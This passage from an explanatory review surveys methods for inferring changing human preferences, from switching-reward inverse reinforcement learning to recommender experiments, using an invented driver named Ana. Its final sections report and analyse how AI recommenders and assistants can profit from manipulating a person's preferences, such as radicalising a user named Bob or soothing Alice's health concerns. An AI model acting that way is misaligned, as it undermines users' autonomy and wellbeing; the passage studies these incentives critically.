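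| Recorded runs | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement with the true stretches (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

Someone who drives to work and back 250 days a year would need 400 years to produce 200,000 trips. The method needs that many trips because it estimates a separate set of probabilities for every square at every moment. By the paper's formula, estimating one probability to within a percentage point, at the 99.99% confidence level used in the experiment, takes about 49,500 visits to that square at that moment. With less data, the algorithm allows a wider margin of error, so a single reward can fit several periods in which the true rewards differed. It therefore missed some changes of reward but never reported too many. Driving models with a few known features should need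 much less data, because they have fewer numbers to estimate.

A bigger problem for driving is that the method pools runs by time step, so it assumes the reward switches at the same moment in every run. If Ana loses patience after four minutes behind a tractor, but meets the tractor at a different time in each drive, pooling the runs will obscure when her reward switches.

### A few shared features

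Shehab and colleagues' other assumption allows the reward to change at every step, but requires it to be a weighted sum of a few features that stay the same. The algorithm has to discover both the features and the weights. If the reward at each step forms one column of a table, the smallest number of features that can produce the table is its rank. Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so the researchers use a standard substitute that computers can minimise efficiently, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Unlike the search for the fewest switches, this method is not guaranteed to find the minimum rank.

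This assumption suits the comparison between Ana and Ben. Both need only two features, speed and closeness to traffic. Ana's weight on speed would jump, while Ben's would climb steadily because his single reward function values speed more with each minute lost. A search for the fewest switches would have to represent Ben's steady climb as a series of steps.

In the test, a simulated agent valued home and water, and the weights it gave them drifted at random. The method recovered both features, although the researchers had to align the results with the true features, since many pairs of features describe the same rewards equally well. They then used the learned rewards to predict behaviour in a grid with added walls. The average log-likelihood, where closer to zero is better, was −1.252, almost the same as the −1.250 for the true reward. A static reward scored −1.324. An earlier method for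 changing rewards, which Ashwood and colleagues (2022) developed for animal behaviour, scored −1.355. In a grid where the agent sometimes got stuck, the earlier method beat the static reward, by −1.278 to −1.328. Allowing for change therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, though the static method was given the true features, which helped it.

### Splitting each record separately

Doctors treat a common infection differently from septic shock, and hospital patients deteriorate at different times, so a method for medical records has to find the changes in each record separately. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) presents such a method, called THEMES, for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which organs fail. The method has to learn from existing records alone because testing a half-learned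 treatment policy on patients would be unethical.

THEMES alternates between dividing each patient's record into stretches with similar patterns of measurements and grouping those stretches by how doctors acted. It learns a treatment policy for each group, then estimates a reward from the groups and uses it to improve the divisions. To avoid too many short stretches, it penalises starting a new stretch between neighbouring measurements. The penalty shrinks as the time between them grows, in proportion to 1/log(e + gap). If time is measured in hours and the reward is left aside, the penalty after a 24-hour gap is about 30% of the penalty with no gap.

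An earlier method by Krishnan and colleagues (2016) split movement at the points where its pattern changed, and treated each stretch as a sub-task with its own reward. Hausman and colleagues (2017) learned the divisions and the skills together, but their method has to try out its policies as it learns. Another earlier method assumed that every stretch has the same length. THEMES significantly outperformed five competing methods on the sepsis task.

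However, a doctor who treats shock more aggressively may have wanted the patient to survive all along. A single reward with the patient's condition as an input could describe the doctor's behaviour equally well, as it does Ben's. Dividing driving records mainly by outside conditions would also cause errors, because it would tend to mark the end of a driver's hurried stretch when the tractor turned off, whether or not the driver had calmed down.

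### Speed against noise

A car that learns while driving can't wait for the complete record. It can keep a running estimate and move it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement. Suppose Ana's weight on speed jumps from 2 to 6. With a fraction of 0.1, the estimate gets within 1 of the new weight after 14 measurements on average, and with 0.01 it takes 138. But the faster estimate is noisier. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 4, it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the slower one. An ordinary average of all measurements keeps getting more precise while the weight stays the same, but after 1,000 measurements at the old weight, it would need 3,000 more to get within 1 of the new one.

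Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use a constant step size in this way to track a whole reward function. Their algorithm estimates the direction in which reward increases from the moves of other learning algorithms as they head towards higher reward. It moves its own point in that direction, giving more weight to moves made near the point, and adds random noise. In the long run, the share of time the point spends in each place is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is a constant, so the logarithm of that share shows the shape of the reward.

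Krishnamurthy and Yin also analyse what happens when the reward jumps according to a Markov chain that the observer does not know. They distinguish rewards that change more slowly than the observer learns, at about the same speed, and faster. In the same-speed case, which is the hardest, the estimate remains random and its behaviour switches along with the reward, whereas in the classical theory of such algorithms it settles into a smooth, predictable path. If the reward jumps much faster than the observer learns, the observer can at best recover an average, much like a static model of Ana. The method also relies on seeing each small step of someone else's learning. Drivers don't reveal those steps, so what applies to cars is mainly the trade-off between speed and noise.

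### Cooperation that comes and goes

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a switching model to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public-goods games. In each round, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. If each point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of four players, contributing a point costs the contributor 0.6 points but gives the group a net gain of 0.6 points. After each round, players see the average contribution of the others.

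The researchers first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar pattern, even if the turning points came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each player moves between two hidden reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish. Adding the second reward function improved predictions on new data more than adding any further ones. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, rose by 75. Lower values are normally better, so the evidence for two reward functions is mixed.

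The most striking group, the "Switchers", made up 21.4% of all participants and moved back and forth between cooperation and selfishness. Their share fell as the games got longer, from 41% of players in 7-round games to 34% in 10-round games and 10% in 20-round games. No group of players in the 30-round games met the definition. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try both approaches at first and settle on one if they have time. However, the Switchers' chance of changing in any round was close to 50%. At exactly 50%, a player's current intention doesn't help predict the next one, and such a player is hard to distinguish from someone who chooses almost at random.

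Switchers also responded little to other people. The correlation between their contributions and those of the rest of the group was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for other players. Another group, who contributed nearly everything at first, then abruptly stopped and never resumed, may be a better example of people whose aims shift with what others do. They stopped in different rounds, which suggests that they were reacting to events rather than planning for the end of the game. But they may have followed one rule throughout, such as "cooperate until somebody lets me down". The model can't show whether their aims changed, because its chance of switching does not depend on what the others have just done. Basu and colleagues did include such a dependence in the reward dynamics they tried to learn from questions.

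Hausladen and colleagues conclude that, whatever the explanation, a partner who waits before retaliating may avoid an unnecessary breakdown in cooperation, because many selfish moves soon reverse. A car could likewise keep trying to cooperate with a driver who has closed the gap once.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A constant step size discards old evidence about every preference at the same rate. This loses useful evidence if only some preferences have changed, as when a car's stored profile is out of date for one bend but right for the rest. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose forgetting only where predictions have started to fail. Their system chooses one of several chatbot responses for a user and receives the user's rating of only that response.

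A neural network predicts the rating, and a matrix records how uncertain the system is about each combination of features. Normally this uncertainty only shrinks. After 99 similar observations it might have fallen from 1 to 0.1, and the system then tends not to try anything else. When a prediction is worse than the recent average for that user, PEARL adds uncertainty back in proportion to the squared error, but only for the combination of features involved. With the paper's standard settings, an error of 0.5 would raise the uncertainty from 0.100 to about 0.112. The system also explores more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. A single error of 0.6 would raise a user's average error from 0.05 to 0.435.

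The tests used real ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored responses from 21 language models, but the drift was simulated. After initial training, the researchers inverted some users' ratings, so that a score of 0.85 out of 1 became about 0.15. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses on the tenth pass through the data. The "greedy" system keeps learning but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

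| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without added uncertainty | Greedy | No further learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy system 0.684. With half the users' ratings inverted, a system that learned only from its latest 1,000 observations scored 0.560, and one that reduced the weight of all its old evidence by 1% at each step scored 0.581. Both did worse than the greedy system, which had no special mechanism for forgetting. Reducing the weight by 0.1% instead gave 0.614, about the same as PEARL without added uncertainty. Reducing the weight of all old evidence equally therefore either lowered the score or barely changed it.

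PEARL's advantage took repeated passes to appear, and real users don't repeat the same few conversations ten times. After a single pass, the greedy system was ahead when 25% of users had changed, and the two were statistically tied when 50% had. When the ratings changed gradually instead of all at once, PEARL beat the greedy system by 3.6 percentage points but beat the version without added uncertainty by only 0.2, so most of the benefit in that case came from exploring more with badly predicted users.

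Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove an upper limit on PEARL's total loss compared with always choosing the best response. They say this loss grows with the number of users who changed, not with the total number of users. That holds only if the system predicts the unchanged users almost perfectly, because the limit also includes the remaining prediction errors for those users at every interaction. The experiments invert all of a user's ratings, which changes everything the user wants, so they don't test the paper's main motivation, a person who starts to want longer answers but still cares about accuracy.

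### Stated priorities that are out of date

Sometimes people do state their priorities, but the statement is inaccurate or late. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, another November paper, study a machine that has to balance several objectives while the weights on them drift, along with a limit on how much cost it may incur at each step. The machine receives a noisy version of the weights and a delayed version of the limit. A neural network makes its own estimate of both from recent history, and the machine blends this with what it was told:

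weight used = (1 − α) × stated weight + α × inferred weight

The blend α is at most α_max, and it falls as the network's uncertainty rises. Suppose the stated weight on speed is 0.3, the inferred weight is 0.7 and α_max is 0.5. The weight would move to 0.5 if the network had no uncertainty, but might move only to 0.33 if its uncertainty were high.

The length of the history involves the same trade-off as the step size. Bui and Huynh show that the error in the inferred weights is at most

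A/√L + (L + 1)/2 × √2 × ρ

where L is the number of past steps used, A measures how noisy the evidence is and ρ is the rate of drift. A longer history averages out more noise but contains more outdated evidence. The best length is roughly proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times faster, the machine should look back only a quarter as far.

This result assumes that the history contains enough information to identify the weights, but the ambiguity result casts doubt on that assumption. In BECON's formal set-up, the scores on each objective don't depend on the hidden weights, and the actions are the machine's own, so the only evidence about the current weights comes from earlier statements of them. The network can smooth out errors in those statements, but it does not learn what a person wants from their behaviour.

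All the drift was simulated, in tasks such as making robots walk and controlling a building's heating. The hidden weights and cost limits changed every 50 steps. BECON had the highest average reward on all eight drifting tasks. Its lead over the best competitor was smallest for the building (7.08 against 7.03) and largest for a simulated humanoid (4.45 against 3.37). BECON never exceeded the cost limit, but its competitors rarely did either.

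In one task, a running robot with five objectives, the reward depended heavily on how far the inferred weights could override the stated ones. The average reward was 6.94 with α_max at 0.25 and 5.31 with the stated weights alone. It fell to 1.66 when Bui and Huynh let a confident network override the stated weights completely. In a walking task with four objectives, the setting made almost no difference.

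## Tastes that change with experience

Most of these methods estimate preferences that a person already has, even if those preferences drift. But someone taking their first trips in an automated car may not know whether they like a brisk ride. Trying one may reveal or change what they enjoy. Their requests change in either case, so a car that observes only the requests will have trouble telling which happened.

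### Helping someone who is still finding out

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person who is still discovering their tastes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person requests an option based on what they have tried and how much they enjoyed it. The robot sees the request but may choose a different option, and the person experiences the reward from the robot's choice. The robot tries to make the total reward as high as possible, but it never observes the rewards.

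Suppose a passenger enjoys 40% of gentle trips and 70% of brisk ones but doesn't know these rates. They follow the win-stay-lose-shift rule, asking for the same style after a good trip and the other style after a bad one.

| Trip | Passenger asks for | Car drives | Enjoyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gentle | Gentle | No |
| 2 | Brisk | Brisk | Yes |
| 3 | Brisk | Gentle | Yes |
| 4 | Gentle | Brisk | |

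The car learns from the request on trip 2 that trip 1 was bad, and from the request on trip 3 that trip 2 was good. It then tries the gentle style again, because one bad trip is little evidence against it. By trip 4 the car has learned that the passenger enjoyed one of two gentle trips and the only brisk one. If it began by treating every enjoyment rate as equally likely, it now estimates the rate at 50% for gentle trips and 67% for brisk ones. It therefore drives briskly, although the passenger has just asked for a gentle ride.

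Without help, this passenger would never stop switching styles. They would choose gentle for a third of their trips and enjoy 60% of all trips, compared with 70% if they always chose brisk. They can do as well as the best possible learner with help, because each request shows exactly whether the last trip was good. Chan and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no rewards and any number of options.

Someone who learns better alone may reveal less. Suppose a passenger has enjoyed eight of ten brisk trips and four of ten gentle ones, and always asks for the style with the better record. They will ask for brisk next time whatever the coming brisk trip is like, so the request tells the car nothing about it. Chan and colleagues derive a general limit from this idea. If a robot is to pick the best of N options with at most a probability f of error, the person's requests must carry at least

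(1 − f) × log₂N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With four options and a 5% chance of error, that is 0.9 bits.

The task is much easier if the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional mistakes. The robot can pick whatever they have requested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long it continues. The same rule can fail with someone who is still learning what they like. If the first few brisk trips happen to disappoint, the passenger asks for gentle ones, the car complies, and neither tries brisk driving again. A better robot would keep making the person try every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follow the most frequent request. In the long run this finds the best option, provided the person asks most often for whichever option has the best record so far.

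Chan and colleagues simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds and received a reward of 0 or 1 each round. The table shows how much a trained robot changed the total reward.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
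| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner finished 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, close to the best unassisted learner, which finished 3.2 points short. The robot slightly harmed the near-optimal learner even when it had the right model, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. Among the learners they tested, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option generally did better with help (the correlation between information revealed and remaining loss was −0.82).

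Win-stay-lose-shift loses some of this advantage if the robot must choose between acting and letting the person act, because signaling then uses up the person's turns. In that version, the trained robot first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally stuck with the option it judged best.

All of these learners were simple programs. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied real people in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They found that working with an AI partner slightly better than the person could greatly improve the person's results, while working with one that was only as good as the person could make them much worse. People also seemed to explore in different ways, so a robot probably can't rely on one model of how they learn.

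The mix of experiences people get also affects what they learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) proposes a theory in which people learn their tastes from varied experience, but learn little when the features they encounter always occur together. If a car's brisk style always combines high speed with short gaps, a passenger who dislikes the style can't tell which of the two they dislike. Their opinions may then seem inconsistent or unstable, even though their taste is fixed and they are learning about it rationally.

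### Equations for a moving taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, drop the assumption that the underlying taste is fixed. They describe a person's taste as a vector, which plays the same role as the weights w, and each item they might see as a vector v. The person's rating of an item is w·v plus noise. Three psychological effects then become three rules for updating w:

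Growing fond of the familiar: w′ = w + γ(v − w)

Responding to surprises: w′ = w + γ|s| × (sign(s) × v − w)

Returning to a baseline: w′ = w + γ(b − w)

Here w′ is the taste after the update, γ sets the speed of change, and b is the person's baseline taste. The surprise s is the arctangent of the current rating minus a weighted average of past ratings. (The printed formula subtracts them the other way round, which would make people turn against pleasant surprises, contrary to the explanation in the text.)

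Suppose a passenger's liking for brisk driving is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each brisk trip has v = 1. With γ = 0.1, the fondness rule raises their liking to −0.35 after one trip and −0.22 after two, regardless of how good the trips were. The passenger begins to like brisk driving after the fourth trip, and their liking reaches 0.48 after the tenth.

Under the surprise rule, a person's liking grows while trips turn out better than expected. Their expectations then rise too, and a slightly disappointing trip can start a decline in liking. In simulations, a system that always recommended the person's favourite produced repeated cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and present them as a prediction to test.

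The baseline rule only partly matches the experiments behind it. In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. But the rule pulls taste towards b at the same rate whether or not the song is playing, so it cannot describe someone who tires of a song and enjoys it again after a break.

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assume that people move towards things they already like and away from things they dislike:

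w′ ∝ w + η(w·v)v

All the vectors have length 1, so the rating w·v runs from −1 to 1. The symbol ∝ means that w′ is rescaled to length 1, and η sets how sensitive the person is.

Their first main result is that if a system shows the same item every time, the person's taste converges to v if they liked the item even slightly at the start, and to −v if they disliked it. With η = 0.1, a liking of 0.1 grows to 0.56 after twenty viewings, while a liking of −0.1 falls to −0.56. (These figures follow the proof because the printed result has the wrong exponent, which makes the change half as fast.) Under the fondness rule, the person who started at −0.1 would soon come to like the item. Repeatedly showing people something they mildly dislike would therefore help to distinguish the two models.

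This makes high ratings almost trivially easy to get, because any item the person likes a little will do. But people with somewhat different tastes can all end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern therefore also ask how a system could recommend things without changing a person's taste. A random mixture of items can work, while repeating one item works only if it matches the person's taste exactly.

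Suppose a person's taste lies midway between two items, 30° from each, and the system shows each item half the time. The items pull the taste in opposite directions, but these pulls cancel on average, so the taste stays close to where it began. If each item is 50° away, the balance is unstable because a small move towards one item weakens the person's liking for the other. They end up liking one and disliking the other. Showing a variety of items therefore does not always keep someone's taste from changing. The proof that a suitable mixture can keep a taste near its starting point also assumes that people become less sensitive with experience. If they don't, their taste keeps fluctuating.

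### Comics and music

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's tastes stay fixed. Online workers read 50 comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Forty people read the series in rotation, while 38 read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if tastes were fixed, each series should have received similar average ratings from the two groups.

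Liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher in rotation, conservative ones 0.45 and family comics 0.29. The other two series showed no significant difference. The higher scores are evidence against a fixed reward for each series, but the cause could be boredom, contrast with the previous comic or when people reached each series. The study did not check whether any change in liking lasted.

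Daily comic readers rated all five series higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated all five higher in rotation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the less frequent readers may still be exploring, or that the two groups tire at different rates. This comparison is less convincing than the main one because each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people per sequence, so a few generous raters could raise a group's scores for every series. The confidence intervals come from resampling individual ratings rather than people, so they probably make the differences look more certain than they are.

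In a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, described in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), people's liking for something typically rose with repeated exposure and then fell. A common explanation is that familiarity makes something more pleasant until it becomes tedious. *Ex2Vec* (2023) found the same rise and fall in music-streaming data for new albums, but a steady decline in listening for classic rock, which many listeners probably knew already.

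Curmei and colleagues' fondness rule cannot reproduce the rise and fall, even when combined with the baseline rule, because with repeated exposure to one item the expected rating still moves in one direction until it levels off. A model of tedium must track recent exposure as well as taste. *SimUSER* (2025) reproduced growing fondness in 50 language-model agents, which gave higher ratings to the film genres they saw most often, but this is not evidence about how people respond.

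### Losing sight of a reason

A driver's priorities can also change without any new taste. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that a person ranks combinations of properties in a stable way but attends to only some properties at a time. If M is the set of properties that currently matter to the person, they prefer option x to option y when

{properties in M that x has} ranks above {properties in M that y has}

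For example, a driver behind a tractor can wait, which is safe, or overtake, which saves time. The driver's stable ranking puts safety above saving time, and saving time above having neither property. When the driver attends to both properties, they wait. If a long delay makes them stop attending to safety, only saving time remains in M, and they overtake, even though they still rank safety above saving time.

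Noticing the lost time would not alone change this driver's decision, because safety would still outweigh it. But it could change the decision of a driver who ranks saving time above safety and normally doesn't think about time. Reminding both drivers of the danger would help tell them apart, because the driver who had lost sight of safety should go back to waiting, while the one who had started to notice time should still overtake.

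Researchers have so much freedom to choose M that the theory could explain almost any behaviour. Dietrich and List reply that researchers can test it once they specify which sets of properties a person may attend to, which situations bring them to mind, or how the person ranks them. In its simple form, the theory also predicts that a driver who attends only to saving time will be indifferent between two equally quick overtakes, even if one leaves a much smaller gap. This prediction is doubtful because impatient drivers presumably still prefer the larger gap. A reduced weight on safety seems more realistic than no attention to it at all.

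The theory does explain why someone might avoid a situation in advance. Dietrich and List's example is a person with an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because they expect the wine to become tempting once they are inside. Ana, the invented driver with calm and hurried modes, might likewise choose a longer route to avoid the tractors. If attention changes what she wants, she has a reason for the detour even if she expects no new information.

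### When only behaviour changes

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, offer a way to check whether a preference changed. Their framework connects a person's behaviour, preferences and capabilities with the choice architecture, meaning the physical and social environment in which they choose. Capabilities and the environment affect behaviour directly and also affect preferences. Preferences and behaviour influence each other.

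Suppose a passenger used to select gentle driving and now selects brisk driving. A software update may have changed the environment by making brisk the default. The passenger may have learned to read in a moving car without feeling sick, so a brisk ride no longer stops them reading. Or they may like brisk driving more than before. Restoring the old default would test the first explanation. If the passenger immediately goes back to gentle rides, the update probably changed only their behaviour.

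This test becomes less reliable with time, because behaviour can create preferences. The passenger may come to like brisk trips after a month of them, even without ever having chosen them. Franklin and colleagues also count habits and emotional reactions as preferences, so by their definition a passenger who selects brisk driving purely out of habit has changed their preference. The researchers' diagram shows which influences to check but not how strong each one is.

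### After the stimulus stops

Imagine that a passenger starts out asking for gentle driving, has a month of brisk trips, and now chooses brisk. They then spend a month without the car. The explanations predict different choices when they return:

| Why they chose brisk | Choice after the break | What could reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| They discovered that they enjoy it | Brisk | Enough bad brisk trips |
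| They grew fond of it through exposure | Brisk | Repeated gentle trips |
| Exposure raised their liking, but a baseline pulls it back | Gentle, if the break is long enough | Time alone |
| They lost sight of safety | Gentle, once they think of safety again | A reminder of the danger |
| The default setting changed | Brisk, while the new default remains | Restoring the old default |

Dean and Morgenstern's model is missing from the table because it cannot explain a passenger who truly disliked brisk driving at first. Under the model, more brisk trips would only have strengthened the dislike.

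Under either discovery or growing fondness, the passenger should still choose brisk trips after a break, so a break alone does not distinguish the two. Ratings after every trip would help. In Chan and colleagues' model, the average enjoyment of brisk trips is the same from the start, and only the requests change as the passenger learns. If fondness is growing, each brisk trip should on average be more enjoyable than the last. If the cause is tedium, enjoyment should fall during a run of similar trips and recover after a break.

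Researchers could observe the driver behind the tractor over several delays to distinguish learning from a shift in attention. Dietrich and List point out that people usually do not unlearn what they have learned, whereas attention can move back and forth. A driver who has learned that a stretch of road is usually clear would probably keep overtaking there on calm days. A driver whose attention shifts would probably overtake after a delay, wait again once calm, and overtake after the next delay. Frustration that builds up and fades could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to try the reminder about safety.

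A large field experiment from June 2026 shows how hard it is to remove a stimulus when the machine is learning too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied 200,000 users of a short-video platform. For one week, when treated users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Their late-night use rose about 14% relative to the control group, and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

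Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an existing demand for celebrity videos and related entertainment that the recommender had failed to detect. Recommendations changed, and over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of videos about games, for example, was about 3.9% larger than in the control group. Luo and colleagues argue against other explanations because persuasion should have faded with the message, novelty should have affected mainly the reminder videos, and greater salience should have stopped mattering once the campaign ended. The campaign resembles Chan and colleagues' robot, which makes people try options they would not have chosen.

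The lasting change in recommendations does not rule out a change in taste, because if the campaign had made people like celebrity videos more, the recommender would have adapted to their new behaviour in the same way. The reminder videos lost their boost after a week, but users kept receiving a different selection of other videos, so the experiment never returned them to their old conditions. To test whether a month of brisk driving has changed a passenger's taste, researchers would have to stop the brisk trips and also reset what the car had learned.

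## Which of a person's changing preferences a machine should serve

Suppose researchers did reset the car and found that a month of brisk trips really had changed what the passenger enjoys. The car would still have to follow either the passenger's original request for gentle trips or the current request for brisk ones. Carroll and colleagues pose the same problem with a woman called Alice, who tells an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

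The assistant may have helped to shape Alice's current preferences, so serving them is less obviously right than it seems. If training rewards the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health rather than urge her to eat well. She would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

### Several reward functions for the same act

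The standard model of planning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version has a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ (tastes, beliefs and moods together) that the person can be in. The machine's actions can change both the world and the person:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

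R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. Any step can be scored using the preferences from any cognitive state, so the preferences Ana has when calm can be used to score an overtake that happens while she is hurried. In Basu and colleagues' reward dynamics, by contrast, each reward function applies only to the choices made in its own mode.

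In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which turns him back.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

According to the original Bob's preferences, the best plan is never to show him this material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, whereas the converted Bob's preferences make it best to always show it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

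They then apply the same numbers to a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so no general rule based only on the rewards and transitions can give both answers, and somebody has to judge which kind of change is legitimate.

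### How far ahead the machine plans

We can tell whether a machine influenced someone only if we know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the person's natural reward evolution as the baseline. This is the set of ways the person's reward function could have changed, with their probabilities, if the machine had always done nothing. A plan influences the person if it leads to a different evolution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every plan that is best under it influences the person, even if the influence is a side effect that does not help achieve the objective.

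Suppose the recommender adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Always showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the recommender does best by converting him.

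Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, when nothing happens by chance and the change is irreversible. If some plan would give the person a higher average reward per step after the change than any plan could without it, then influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the reward lost in bringing about the change is limited while the gain keeps accumulating. The result holds whether or not the person wanted to change. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him.

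Planning only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it can do harm in other cases. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later leaves users distrusting the recommendations, and a one-step planner doesn't account for that later effect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as slowly building up an addictive habit. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps. Real systems are unlikely to behave so strangely, but the examples show that neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is always safe.

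It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but pick the one predicted to lead to the longest session. If its makers keep retraining it on the results, then under idealised conditions it will eventually make the same choices as a system that plans over the whole session. The same could happen with a car that chose each manoeuvre by the predicted rating for the whole trip.

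### Eight candidate objectives

If no horizon is safe, the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Appeal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | They are the one living through it | The machine gains by moving them into a state in which they give higher scores |
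| Final reward | The person at the end | Hindsight is often better informed | Any manipulation pays if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Later changes don't count, so there seems to be no reason to cause them | It locks in old preferences, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the machine | It leaves room for growth | The machine can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them |
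| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only plans that leave their natural evolution unchanged are allowed | It excludes influence by definition | It may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The machine can't plan to exploit later changes | It ignores delayed harm and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a fully informed one | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person |
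| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No version does worse than under inaction | Inaction may be the only plan allowed |

Serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, and by his new preferences each further step as a poet is worth −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

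In another of their examples, a robot and a person play a cooking game together. The person at first wants to carry plates, but comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys carrying onions can collect more reward. A robot that maximises real-time or final reward would block the plates until the person gives in and carries onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would block the onions, in case the person started to like them. As when LILI steers its partners, the robot would influence the person without needing a reward for influence itself.

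Across five worked examples, only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoided every outcome that Carroll and colleagues judged undesirable, mostly by having the machine do nothing.

Designers who use a static model usually end up with one of these objectives without having chosen it. Inverse reinforcement learning is closest to initial reward, if giving demonstrations doesn't change the person. A recommender trained on clicks is closest to real-time reward. A system that learns from ratings given after the whole interaction is closest to final reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, and a real system may well serve an arbitrary mixture of objectives.

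### An illustration behind the tractor

Ana's case, with invented numbers, shows how much the objectives can differ on an ordinary road. As before, her weight on speed is 2 when she is calm and 6 when she is hurried, and her weight on closeness is −5. Suppose she has only half calmed down when she arrives, so her weight on speed is 4. The car can stay behind the tractor (speed 0.4, closeness 0.1), overtake on the next straight (speed 0.6, closeness 0.2) or overtake now through a tight gap (speed 0.9, closeness 0.5).

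| | Stay behind | Overtake on the next straight | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana setting out, calm | **0.3** | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Ana behind the tractor, hurried | 1.9 | 2.6 | **2.9** |
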